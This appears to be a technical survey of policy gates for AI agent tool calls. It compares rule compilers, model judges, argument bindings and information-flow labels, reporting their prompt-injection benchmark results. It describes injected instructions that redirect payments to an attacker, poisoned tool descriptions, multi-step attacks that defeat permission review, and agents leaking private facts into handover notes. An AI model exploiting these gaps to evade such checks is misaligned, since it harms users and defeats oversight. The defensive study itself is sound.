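A certified change can still be dangerous. For example, adding a second permission to delete A preserves every old workflow, but it also lets the agent delete A twice. The shop has to test separately that forbidden calls still fail. Agenra can search for forbidden sequences, but the search time grows quickly with sequence length. In a task with six tools, checking every sequence of up to six steps took 0.8 seconds, and extending the check to eight steps took 154 seconds. Certifying a revision took about a tenth of a second.

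Errors in rules may well block legitimate work more often than they let attacks through. When the researchers made 67 systematic changes to their policies, 22 changes blocked useful work, 5 allowed something forbidden, and 2 did both. The rest had no effect on the results or produced invalid policies.

### What rules cannot check

A gate can't enforce a requirement that is missing from its rules. The τ²-bench policies tell agents to make only one tool call at a time, but Palumbo and colleagues left this out of their Datalog rules. Airline agents made several calls at once in 34.5% of their tool-using turns without FORGE and in 34.0% with it.

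Shivakumar and colleagues had a similar gap in their rules for a task that sends the public parts of a private report to Alice. The rules required public text and Alice's correct address, but didn't require the text to come from the report. When they replayed calls from their agent tests, the gate accepted five that sent other text. They added a rule that the text must come from the tool that extracts the report's public fields. With this rule, the gate refused all five calls and still allowed every legitimate way of completing the task. But the rule doesn't check what went into the tool, so an attacker's text would pass if the agent ran it through the tool first.

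Rules also can't use information that is missing from the fields they read. The finished refund rule allows a full $60 refund when only the $15 mug arrived broken, because the request doesn't identify the damaged item. The shop could add an item field, look up that item's price and refuse any higher refund, but the model would still choose the item from the customer's message. If it named the other item in the order, which cost $45, the rule would allow a $45 refund.

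Shi and colleagues say Progent cannot stop a related attack, in which an attacker persuades the agent to prefer a particular product among several valid choices, because all of those choices satisfy the rules.

A FORGE rule can use a language model to judge text. In one deployment, a personal assistant was allowed to tell its owner's manager when the owner was free, but not why the owner was busy. A model checked each reply for reasons such as medical appointments, and FORGE blocked replies that contained them. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that this check is probabilistic and that each miss is a privacy breach. The shop could use a model to check whether the ticket describes a broken mug, but the refund would then depend again on a model's reading of text that a customer wrote.

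## Turning a written policy into rules that can run

Most organisations' policies, unlike the shop's one-sentence refund policy, are long documents written for staff, who can tell rules from advice. Before a gate can enforce such a document, someone has to pick out the rules and rewrite them in a form the gate can run.

The airline policy in τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark, is 167 lines long. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) divides it into 43 requirements. A gate could check 14 of them from a call's arguments alone, such as the limit of five passengers per booking. According to the paper's labels for the other 29, ten need only a lookup, for example to see whether a flight has already departed, and 19 depend at least partly on the conversation, such as whether the customer agreed to the change.

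An engineer can write the rules by hand, as in the previous section. A language model can also read the policy and the conversation and judge each call as it comes, or it can draft rules once for ordinary software to enforce. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) compared these methods in *NOMOS* on the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, with five attempts at each. The agent was gemma-4-26B, a fairly small open model.

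| Method | Preparation | Model calls for checking, in 250 attempts | Attempts that succeeded | Tasks that succeeded all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | None | 0 | 39.2% | 20.0% |
| 16 hand-written rules | An engineer's time | 0 | 42.8% | 28.0% |
| 10 rules drafted by the small model | 40 model calls | 0 | 47.6% | 32.0% |
| 14 rules drafted by a leading model | 40 model calls, costing $1.02 | 0 | 46.4% | 30.0% |
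| A model judging each state-changing call | A generated checklist | 347 | 47.2% | 38.0% |

With only 50 tasks, most of the differences among the four methods could be due to chance. But the average attempt took 74% longer with the judge than with the drafted rules. The judge also needed a strong model, since only 16% of tasks succeeded every time when a local model was the judge.

Drafted rules are attractive because they run in microseconds and a person can read them in advance. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a commercial service that converts plain English into Cedar rules. But a first draft is often wrong. In 200 cases with a known correct answer, *AutoCedar* (2026) found that a model writing Cedar directly produced a policy equivalent to the correct one 66% of the time. A method that included checking the drafts with Cedar's own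 tools and returning the errors to the model raised this to 89%.

### How NOMOS drafts rules

NOMOS is a compiler, a program that translates the policy document into rules for a gate. It works in four passes:

1. Ordinary code splits the document into clauses and records which section each one came from.
2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules. It does this five times, and a candidate needs a majority of the five runs to survive.
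3. Ordinary code checks each candidate against the tools' schemas, and repairs or rejects the faulty ones.
4. Ordinary code writes out the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from, and a report of every repair and rejection.

In the second pass, the model only picks a condition from a fixed list and proposes which tools to block under that condition. When Yu and colleagues let the model write rules more freely, some were backwards and blocked exactly what the policy permits. A person has to prepare the list for each kind of business, including the code that evaluates each condition, the arguments that code reads and the tools that can satisfy the condition.

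Each finished rule is either a prohibition, which blocks a call while its condition holds, or a precondition, which blocks a call until its condition holds. When a fact is missing, a precondition blocks the call, while a prohibition lets it through, much like the Cedar rule with a missing field. NOMOS therefore prefers preconditions for requirements such as customer confirmation.

The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so it ignores an agent's claim that the customer agreed. Each confirmation covers only one attempt. In one recorded case, a booking failed because of a formatting error, and the agent retried without asking again. The gate blocked the retry because the customer had confirmed only the first attempt.

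### Rules that could not work

The model's five runs produced 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for the retailer. Static checks, which examine a rule without running it, repaired or rejected 29 of the airline candidates (37%) and 7 of the retail ones (13%). One misread sentence can account for several of these repairs and rejections, because the model read each sentence five times.

| Defect | Airline | Retail |
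|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule requires confirmation for read-only tools | 5 | 0 |
| The condition reads an argument the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool can ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool, with no basis for narrowing it | 11 | 2 |

The retail policy tells staff to authenticate the customer at the start by finding their user ID, either from an email address or from a name and postcode. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that look up the user ID, so no conversation could get past the first step. NOMOS repaired the rule by exempting those two tools.

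The airline policy requires an explicit "yes" from the customer before any change to a booking. The model also attached this requirement to eight read-only tools, so the agent would have needed the customer's permission to check a flight's status. NOMOS kept the requirement only for tools that change something.

A larger model doesn't remove the need for these checks. The leading model in the comparison wrote an authentication rule covering all 14 of the airline's tools. The airline has no authentication tool, so the rule would have refused every call.

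After merging duplicates and dropping candidates without a majority, NOMOS had ten airline rules and five retail rules. In a separate test on a fixed set of candidates, Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules could never have worked, whereas every rule could work with the checks on.

NOMOS checks for such deadlocks one rule at a time, so it can pass two rules that each block the tools needed to satisfy the other. AgentCore analyzes new rules alongside existing ones, but it would probably miss this problem too, unless the rules recorded which tool satisfies which condition.

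### Replaying rules on recorded conversations

A rule can pass every static check and still mean the opposite of the policy. While developing NOMOS, Yu and colleagues compiled a telecoms policy that requires staff to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule banned payment requests for overdue bills, the only bills for which the agent should send them.

They caught this by replaying the rules over recorded conversations from an agent with no gate. For each pairing of a rule with a tool, they counted how many calls the rule would have refused, using only conversations in which the agent completed its task. The telecoms rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests, or 95.9%. The same condition guarded the tool for restoring a phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. The fault was therefore in one pairing, and deleting the whole rule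 would have removed a useful protection.

The test needs no model calls and can use conversations the organisation already has. It flags any pairing that refuses at least 90% of calls, and it flagged none of the final airline and retail rules. But a faulty rule can fall below that threshold. One airline rule, based on the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", stops the agent from using the flight-change tool on any basic economy booking, even though the same tool also changes a passenger's cabin, which the policy allows for basic economy. In successful conversations, the airline rules together would have refused 72% of calls to this tool, so the test did not flag the problem. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake.

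High refusal rates can also have a harmless cause. The confirmation rule would have refused five of six bookings in successful conversations, mostly because the agent made several changes after a single "yes". With a live gate, the agent could have asked again. A replay can't show this because the recorded conversation continues unchanged after a refusal. It also gives no information about tools that had no calls in successful conversations, such as the one for sending travel certificates.

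### Results with no attacker

To measure violations, Yu and colleagues used a separate set of hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for the retailer. They replayed the conversations against these rules and calculated the share of state-changing calls that broke at least one. Calls that the gate refused don't count because they never ran.

The result depends on whether the confirmation requirement means a new "yes" for every change or one "yes" for several changes that the agent announced together.

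| | Strict, no gate | Strict, with gate | Permissive, no gate | Permissive, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% (234 of 353) | 2.6% (3 of 116) | 36.8% | 2.6% |
| Retail | 30.8% (188 of 611) | 6.9% (40 of 582) | 13.6% | 5.3% |

The retail result is more convincing. The agent made almost as many changes as before, but far fewer of them broke the policy. Its success rate went from 52.4% to 50.2%, a difference that could be chance.

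In the airline tests, the gate blocked 226 attempted changes, and the agent completed only a third as many changes as before. Its success rate still rose, but the benchmark may overstate the benefit of a strict gate. Kang and colleagues found that the correct outcome in 24 of the 50 airline tasks is to refuse the customer's request, so an agent that never changed anything might pass nearly half of them. When Yu and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, the gate let through 28 changes in 250 attempts, and success rose from 22.8% to 46.8%.

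A compiler can miss requirements in a policy. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 fell under two requirements that NOMOS never turned into rules, one of which governs where a refund may go. A shop that relied on this rule set could still send $60 to the account ending 8812. The hand-written rules had also missed these violations at first. Yu and colleagues found the gap when they audited a sample of calls, and correcting it raised the measured retail violation rate with the gate from 3.3% to 6.9%.

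### Results under attack

AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark, has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each of its four areas. The banking policy became three rules. The agent may pay only a recipient whom the user named or who appears in the account's history. It may set only a password that the user supplied. It may make a change only if the user asked for one.

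The evaluation covered 288 banking cases, each pairing a user's task with an attack. The gate reduced the number of successful attacks from 134 (46.5%) to zero. The agent still tried to make the attacker's call in 122 cases, and the gate blocked every one. So few rules were enough because most of the attacks used different stories but needed a payment to an unknown account.

In another 8 of the 288 cases, the agent sent money the user had not asked it to send. The attacker wanted a payment whose details included the account number of one of the user's friends. The agent misunderstood and paid someone already in the account's history, usually that friend, for a total of $710. The policy permits payments to known payees, so the gate allowed them. AgentDojo doesn't count these as successful attacks because the attacker received nothing. With Llama-3.3-70B, the same thing happened in 11 of 140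 cases, for a total of $41,250.

The third rule doesn't stop these payments because it treats any payment to a known payee as one the user requested.

| AgentDojo area | Attack success, no gate | Attack success, with gate | Ordinary tasks completed, no gate | Ordinary tasks completed, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
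| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The rules severely limited the agent in Slack, where ordinary tasks often involve a link or channel that the agent finds by reading messages. Because the rules allow only targets that the user named, they blocked these tasks along with the attacks.

Some of the first rules for the Slack, travel and workspace tests had no effect because they used the wrong argument names. One prohibition checked an argument called `recipient`, but the email tool's argument is named `recipients`, so the rule allowed every email. In the workspace tests, attacks succeeded about as often as with no gate. Yu and colleagues added a check that compares argument names and substitutes a broader condition when they don't match. Two sets of Slack rules differed only in this repair, which cut successful attacks from 14.3% to 0% but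 also cut completed tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%.

Yu and colleagues published the rules, but the compiler and gate are proprietary, so another team can't yet compile a different policy to see whether the defect rates hold.

### A model that judges every call

Kang and colleagues' PolicyGuard uses a second model to check each state-changing call against the conversation, the full policy and a checklist for that tool before the call runs. The model either passes the call or blocks it and sends the agent a message identifying what is missing, such as the customer's confirmation of the price.

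This suits the 19 airline requirements that depend on conversation. Fixed software can detect the word "yes", but it can't reliably check whether the agent first listed the details the customer was agreeing to. FORGE's published airline rules match keywords, so a paraphrase can defeat them.

Kang and colleagues ran each airline task four times and counted the tasks that succeeded every time. They compared PolicyGuard with ToolGuard, whose generated code can't read the conversation.

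| Agent | No check | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

Most of the gain came from tasks where the agent should refuse. With PolicyGuard, all three agents got all 24 of those right every time. On the 26 tasks that required a change, only Sonnet improved, from 13 to 15. The overall gains were much smaller in retail and telecoms, at about one percentage point each.

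A separate judge helped more than asking the agent to check itself. GPT-5.4 reached 50% when it reviewed its own calls with the same policy and checklist, compared with 58% with a separate judge. The judge also needed to see the conversation. In a version without the checklist, none of the 104 attempts at tasks requiring a change succeeded when the judge couldn't see it.

The judge's mistakes are harder to predict than a rule's. It once rejected "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment" because the customer had not replied with the single word "yes". In another case, it accepted the agent's claim that a gift card would cover a fare difference, and the airline's system then rejected the payment. A fixed rule that looked up the balance would have avoided the second mistake.

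The median check took between 7.9 and 19.2 seconds, depending on the model. A smaller judge cut GPT-5.4's delay to 2.6 seconds, though the share of tasks that always succeeded fell to 52%. A model can also be trained as the judge. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that a trained judge reduced attack success by 40 to 44% relative to putting the policy in the agent's prompt, and wrongly refused fewer requests.

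For the shop, I would use fixed rules to check the amount, destination and order, and a judge only for questions such as whether the customer reported a broken mug. The judge should be able to block a refund the rules allow, but never approve one they forbid.

### What a proof covers

VeriGuard, by Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), takes generated rules further by proving that they meet a specification. A model writes the policy as a Python function, along with a contract stating what must be true before and after the function runs. VeriGuard asks the user about ambiguities, runs generated tests, and then uses a program called Nagini to attempt the proof. The standard notation is

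{C<sub>pre</sub>} p {C<sub>post</sub>},

which means that if the conditions C<sub>pre</sub> hold when the function p starts, the conditions C<sub>post</sub> will hold when it finishes. For the shop, C<sub>post</sub> might say that whenever the function allows a refund, the amount is no more than the customer paid minus any earlier refunds. If the function breaks the contract, the verifier returns an error that the model can use to fix the code.

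But a model also writes the contract. If the contract leaves out the destination, the function can pass the proof and still allow a refund to the account ending 8812. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a person must check that the contract matches what the user meant. Another model fills in the function's arguments from the agent's text while the agent runs, so even a correct function can receive the wrong amount.

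VeriGuard reduced attack success to zero with all four models tested on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents. A simpler defence, which asked a model whether each action complied with the policy, also reduced it to zero, but agents completed more of their tasks with VeriGuard (for example, 63.3% instead of 40.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash). When the researchers added VeriGuard's steps one at a time, attack success reached zero before they added the proof step. The results support the method as a whole but don't show how much the proof contributes.

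ActGov uses a solver, as Progent does, but to check the whole rule set before deployment. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, have a model propose rules from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and attacks that got through. The rules refer to a fixed set of facts, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. For each safety requirement A, the solver looks for a combination of facts r and a decision v that satisfy

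P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v),

meaning that the policy P produces the decision but the decision breaks the requirement. If the solver finds one, the model revises the rules. If it finds none, an administrator reviews them, and fixed software then applies them to each call. As with VeriGuard, a model supplies some of the facts during use, and the proof doesn't cover its mistakes.

ActGov stopped all attacks in the AgentDojo test cases with four models, although only 3 to 7% had succeeded without it. With DeepSeek-v4-pro, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 87.8% to 75.5%. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with less predictable tasks, attack success fell from 8.6% to 0.7% and task completion from 76.7% to 60%.

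The rules didn't transfer well between benchmarks. When Zhang and colleagues used the AgentDojo rules on AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of ordinary tasks. With the AgentDyn rules on AgentDojo, it completed 22.4%. An organization that adds tools or gives its agent new kinds of work should expect to revise a generated rule set, even if the old one passed the solver's checks.

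### Reviewing a generated rule set

The shop can review a set of drafted rules as follows, whichever system produced them:

1. Number every requirement in the written policy, and note whether checking it takes the call's arguments, a record or the conversation. If the gate can't check a requirement, assign it to a person or a model judge, or take the tool away from the agent.
2. Match each requirement to its rules, and each rule to a sentence in the policy. Kang and colleagues did this for PolicyGuard's checklist, which a second model had already reviewed. Of the 43 requirements, the checklist covered 34 exactly and 8 partly, and missed one. Two of its 48 items had no basis in the policy.
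3. Compare numbers and qualifying words. PolicyGuard's checklist gave some passengers three free bags where the policy gives them four. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes an automatic check for phrases such as "their own records" and "pending", which alerts the model if its rule has no matching condition.
4. Run the static checks. Confirm that every condition reads an argument the tool actually has, and that the agent can satisfy each precondition without using a tool the rules block. Look at the rules together as well as one by one.
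5. Ask someone who hasn't seen the rules to write test calls from the policy, with at least one permitted and one forbidden call for each requirement. Include amounts exactly at each limit. AutoCedar follows a similar principle by fixing what the rules must achieve before the model writes any.
6. Replay the rules over recorded conversations. Investigate every pairing of a rule and a tool that often refuses calls in successful conversations, including those below NOMOS's 90% threshold. List the pairings for which there are no recorded calls, and test those separately.
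7. Run the rules on live traffic in log-only mode, with the existing controls still in force, and have staff who know the policy read the refusals and a sample of the approvals. Start enforcing the rules once those decisions are right, and repeat the review whenever the policy or a tool changes.

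## Tying each argument to what the user asked for

The shop can check a refund against its own records, which already contain the right amount and card, but other calls have no such record. Suppose the shop's owner asks an assistant agent to pay $100 to BillPay, and a standing rule lets the agent make payments of up to $500. The agent then reads a message from a stranger telling it to send the $100 to Mallory instead. If the agent follows that instruction, it calls the right tool with the right amount, so the rule allows the payment.

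A list of approved payees would stop this payment, but it would also stop the first payment to any new supplier and allow a payment to the wrong supplier on the list. The right recipient depends on what the owner asked for this time, so the gate has to compare the argument with the request.

In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) counted how often this situation arises in AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark. In 85 of the 629 pairings they examined of an ordinary task with an attack, the attack needed only tools that the task already used, and changed an argument such as the recipient. In banking, this was true of 42 of the 144 pairings. A defence that hides tools the task doesn't need stopped many of the other attacks but did noticeably worse on these.

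### Fixed, derived and free arguments

ToolFence is a gate that gives every argument a binding, which is a rule about where its value may come from.

| Binding | Permitted values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The exact value in the user's request, or in a trusted record that the application chose before the task began | "Pay $100 to BillPay" fixes the recipient and the amount |
| Derived | A value that appeared in the result of a named tool during this session | "Pay the bill in this file" takes the recipient from the file |
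| Free | Anything the agent chooses, because the argument doesn't decide who or what the call affects | The wording of a note on the payment |

If an argument is derived and its source tool hasn't run yet, ToolFence refuses the call.

The bindings are part of a permission record, which ToolFence writes as

γ = (tool, operation, effect, r, E, κ, {p<sub>i</sub> ↦ β<sub>i</sub>}).

The effect is a broad class such as reading, communication or payment. The flag r marks a permission the agent may reuse freely, E lists the evidence the call depends on, and κ is the number of times the agent may use the permission. Each argument p<sub>i</sub> has a binding β<sub>i</sub>. In simplified form, the record for the owner's payment is:

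```json
{
  "tool": "send_money",
  "effect": "FINANCIAL",
  "bindings": {
    "recipient": { "fixed": "BillPay" },
    "amount": { "fixed": 100 }
  },
  "uses": 1
}
```

ToolFence calls this record a capability. Like the capability in Hardy's solution to the confused deputy problem, it ties a permission to one object, so permission to pay BillPay does not cover payments to anyone else.

### Checking the payment

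Ordinary code compares each proposed call with the permission records, without consulting a language model. A call may run only if some record satisfies all four parts of this condition:

StageOK ∧ ToolEffectOK ∧ BindOK ∧ (κ<sup>free</sup> > 0)

The task must have reached the stage where the permission applies, the tool and its effect must match the record, every argument must satisfy its binding, and the permission must have at least one use left. The table shows three calls the agent might propose, in order.

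| Condition | $100 to Mallory | $100 to BillPay | $100 to BillPay again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Passes | Passes | Fails: the payment stage is over |
| Tool and effect | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Bindings | Fails: Mallory is not BillPay | Passes | Passes |
| Uses remaining | Passes: one | Passes: one | Fails: none |
| **Decision** | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |

ToolFence stores the text that mentions Mallory because a derived argument may need a value from a tool result. But it keeps tool results separate from permissions, and no tool result can create or change a permission. The researchers describe this as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places when a condition holds. Permissions and tool results occupy different places, and a payment needs a token from the permissions place.

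ToolFence reserves a use in the same step as the decision, as the shop's gateway does with its daily allowance. It restores the use only if it can verify that nothing happened.

### Drafting permissions before the agent reads anything

Every request needs these records, and the owner is unlikely to write them, so ToolFence has a separate language model draft them before the agent starts work. This model receives only a manifest of the tools and the authenticated request, which is text the application knows came from the user. It never receives emails, web pages or outside suppliers' descriptions of their tools, so instructions hidden in them can't influence the permissions.

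The prompt tells the model to propose the fewest permissions that will complete the task. A request to book a flight permits a flight booking but not a hotel reservation, and mentioning a file doesn't permit deleting it. For each call that changes something, the model has to quote the words in the request that justify it, and ordinary code checks the quotation against the request. The code also takes each tool's effect from the manifest, regardless of what the model proposed, so the manifest has to be correct. If it marked the recipient of a payment as a free argument, the gate would accept any recipient.

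A draft made this early will miss some legitimate steps. If the owner asks the agent to reply to an email and attach a particular file from a cloud drive, the agent may have to search the drive first, and the draft may not permit the search. ToolFence refuses the call but passes the missing permission to another isolated model for review. The reviewer gets the user's request, the tool's effect, and the intended origin of each argument. It doesn't get the arguments' values, which makes it harder for injected text to reach it.

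The reviewer is instructed to deny any permission that serves a goal the user didn't request, or in which the agent would make up a sensitive value, such as a recipient. If the reviewer approves, ToolFence adds the permission and the agent has to propose the call again, which must meet the same four conditions as any other call. ToolFence can reuse an approved pattern in later sessions, for example that payments must take their recipient from the user's request, but it never reuses the recipient itself.

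### ToolFence's results

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four benchmarks. The table gives their results with Qwen3-max as the agent. AgentLAB spreads an attack over several emails, calendar entries and files, so that the harmful step comes only after a series of legitimate ones.

| Benchmark | Kind of attack | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ToolFence | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, ToolFence |
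|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Instructions in data the agent reads | 21.2% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| Agent Security Bench | Injected tool results and poisoned memory | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
| MCPTox | Poisoned tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 65.4% |
| AgentLAB | Long multi-step attacks | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 61.1% |

Checking each argument against the user's request disrupts ordinary work only slightly. On AgentDojo, the agent even completed more of the user's tasks while under attack, 62.1% with the check and 55.2% without it, presumably because a refused call left it free to return to the task.

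The bindings account for much of the protection. With Llama-3.3-70B on Agent Security Bench, removing them raised attack success from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the review of unforeseen steps left attack success about the same but cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% completed with no defence. A fixed permission list therefore isn't practical for this kind of work. Asking a model to judge every call was slower than ToolFence and let through slightly more attacks.

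The AgentLAB result shows that the method is weak when an attacker plants false options in several records until the harmful step looks like a necessary part of the task. The reviewer may then grant a permission that is too broad. Attacks also succeeded against the other models, 38.3% of the time with Llama-3.3-70B and 20.1% with GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers replayed attacks prepared against a different model, so an attacker who could practise against ToolFence might succeed more often.

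In a separate test, ToolFence allowed five of 285 unauthorised proposals. All five came from one task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a "new landlord". The binding accepted the number because it appeared in the request. Checking where a value came from cannot protect a user who was deceived before making the request.

### Tracking the data itself

For each call, ToolFence works out what each argument may contain. CaMeL and FIDES instead label each value when it enters the system and copy those labels to everything the agent makes from it.

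CaMeL uses two language models, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains. A privileged model turns the user's request into a plan, written as a short program, and never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those labels against a policy. If an injected email changes the recipient's address, the label shows that the new address came from the email, and the policy can block the call.

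The programs are written in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that some of the Python features it keeps, such as exceptions that change the order of execution, make it hard to prove where information can go. The paper recommends a simpler language designed for the purpose. The approach is also slow. In ToolFence's tests, an average AgentDojo run took 81.7 seconds with CaMeL, 10.3 with ToolFence and 6.3 with no defence.

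FIDES, a Microsoft system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, gives each value two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label can be a list of the people who may read the value. If the agent makes a value z from x and y, then z is untrusted if either of them is, and

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y),

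so only people who may read both x and y may read z.

FIDES can't determine which words in a model's context influenced its answer, so it treats all of them as influences. Once the model has read one email from outside, FIDES treats everything the model writes afterwards as untrusted. A policy that requires payments to be based on trusted data would then block every payment for the rest of the task.

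FIDES hides untrusted results from the main model. It stores each one in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name, such as `#read_emails_0`. Suppose the user asks the agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The main model calls a quarantined model to summarise the variable's contents, receives the name of a new variable holding the summary, and uses that name to send the summary to the colleague. Whether to send the message and to whom depend only on the user's request. An instruction in one of the emails could still spoil the summary, for example by making it empty, but it couldn't redirect the message.

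Sometimes the next step depends on what the emails contain, such as when the user wants a calendar entry only if somebody has asked for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to "true" or "false" and let the main model read it. The answer is still untrusted, but a policy can accept it because one bit is too small to hold an instruction.

The main model can also open a variable and read all of it, but this makes its context untrusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists this ability as a difference from CaMeL, whose plan cannot depend on what the tools return.

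With its policies in force, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. The benchmark's automatic scoring counted three successes, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and found that none was real. The labels follow data that the agent copies or combines, but they are known to miss information that someone could infer from which tools the agent called. For example, if an agent contacts a particular clinic only when a test result is positive, the call reveals the result.

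### An allowed recipient and the wrong data

Labels can catch a problem that checking the recipient can't. Suppose an employee asks the support agent to email the courier about a late parcel. The agent is allowed to use the email tool, and the employee supplied the courier's address. The agent writes a summary from the order and the customer's message, in which the customer said the parcel contains medicine and described the illness it treats.

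| Data | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| Delivery address | Shop staff, courier |
| Customer's message | Shop staff, customer |
| Summary of both | Shop staff |

Only people who appear in both of the first two rows may read the summary, which leaves just the shop's staff. FIDES's confidentiality policy allows a message only if every recipient may read its contents. The courier may not read the summary, so the gate blocks the email. The gate allows the email if the agent sends only the delivery address.

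The manifest may well mark the message body as free, since the agent has to write it. ToolFence would then allow the original email, because the recipient is fixed by the request and correct, and the gate doesn't check free arguments.

FIDES would also allow it under a looser policy from Kolluri and colleagues, which lets a message go out if either its recipients may read the contents or the agent decided to send it before reading anything untrusted. The second condition is based on the assumption that the user meant to share the data. That is reasonable protection against an attacker, but there is no attacker here, and the employee probably didn't know what the summary would contain. To prevent this, an organization has to require in every case that the recipients be allowed to read the contents.

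Somebody also has to assign the labels. An email system can list a message's sender and recipients as its readers, but most databases have no such list for each field, so the shop would have to write one.

### How often agents share too much

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ToolPrivacyBench*, measured how often agents make this mistake with nobody attacking them. Their benchmark has 2,150 business tasks that use several tools, in fields such as healthcare, insurance and tax. For each task, they listed the private facts involved and decided which tools need each one. Part of the list for a healthcare task looks like this:

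| Private fact | Registration | Payment | Prescription | Notification | Handover to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Symptom | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Last digits of card | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Status of the case | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Nine agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, then carried out the tasks in simulated business systems that recorded every argument the agents sent. In the 1,150 tasks that the researchers wrote themselves, the agents scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for completing the work. But when they had an opportunity to send a tool a fact it didn't need, they did so between 16.5% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) and 28.6% (GLM 5.1) of the time. Kimi K2.5 had one of the two highest scores for completing tasks but sent the unneeded fact 27.8% of the time, so agents that are better at completing tasks don't necessarily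 send fewer unneeded facts.

The leaks were concentrated in text that agents write for other people. Agents disclosed 51.4% of the forbidden facts they could have put in support tickets and 34.8% of those they could have put in handover notes. More than 80% of the non-empty message, description and work-note fields contained at least one fact that the tool shouldn't have received.

In one healthcare task, GPT-5.5 sent the right details to the registration and payment tools, then put the patient's name, phone number, symptom and card digits into an administrative summary. In a software task, the agent replaced an exposed API key as asked, then copied the old key and the address of the production database into a handover note for the engineering team.

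These rates come from made-up data, and the agents never received the list of which tool needed which fact, so an agent with clear instructions might do better. The result is still a reason to be wary of checks that look only at structured fields, because an agent can write a symptom in a payment tool's note field even if the tool has no argument for symptoms.

Labels would stop many of these disclosures, but they would often block a whole handover note because of one sentence. Where possible, it is simpler to limit what the agent can write. The shop's handover tool could accept only a ticket number, a status from a list and the next action, and staff who need more could open the ticket with their own access. For fields that must allow free text, the gate could check for facts the manifest doesn't allow that tool to receive, and remove them or return the call to the agent.

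### Checking both the data and the permission

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in *PACE* and tested each separately. PACE records an origin for every argument by matching it against values that appeared earlier. One check looks for a recorded path by which untrusted or secret data could reach a harmful effect, such as a payment. The other compares the call's effects with permissions derived from the user's request, much as ToolFence does.

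Their comparison used 1,167 cases from several benchmarks, with Qwen-3.8-27B as the agent. AgentDyn is the benchmark with less predictable tasks.

| Checks in force | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Data paths only | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
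| Permissions only | 0.0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Both | 0.0% | 65.2% | 1.7% | 36.7% |

Blocking every harmful effect that untrusted data could reach stopped the attacks, but it also stopped nearly all of the agent's work. An agent reads outside text in order to use it, so a path from that text to a payment or a message is normal. The permissions add the missing information about which effects the user wanted. When both checks are on, PACE can restore a call that the path check blocked if the permissions cover it, which is why the third and fourth rows are so similar.

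On the full benchmarks, PACE lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by less than three percentage points. The much larger loss on AgentDyn in the table comes from a smaller selection with a different mix of tasks, and deployers should probably expect results to vary this much between kinds of work. With PACE, the most effective group of AgentDojo attacks against GPT-5.6-luna still succeeded 8.1% of the time, down from 100%.

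The researchers also had a program search for attacks aimed at 30 actions outside the user's permissions. It succeeded for 21 of them with no defence and for none with PACE. They proved that PACE's data-path check separates dangerous data from harmful effects, but only for a stricter version that never restores a blocked call. All the tests used the version that can restore blocked calls.

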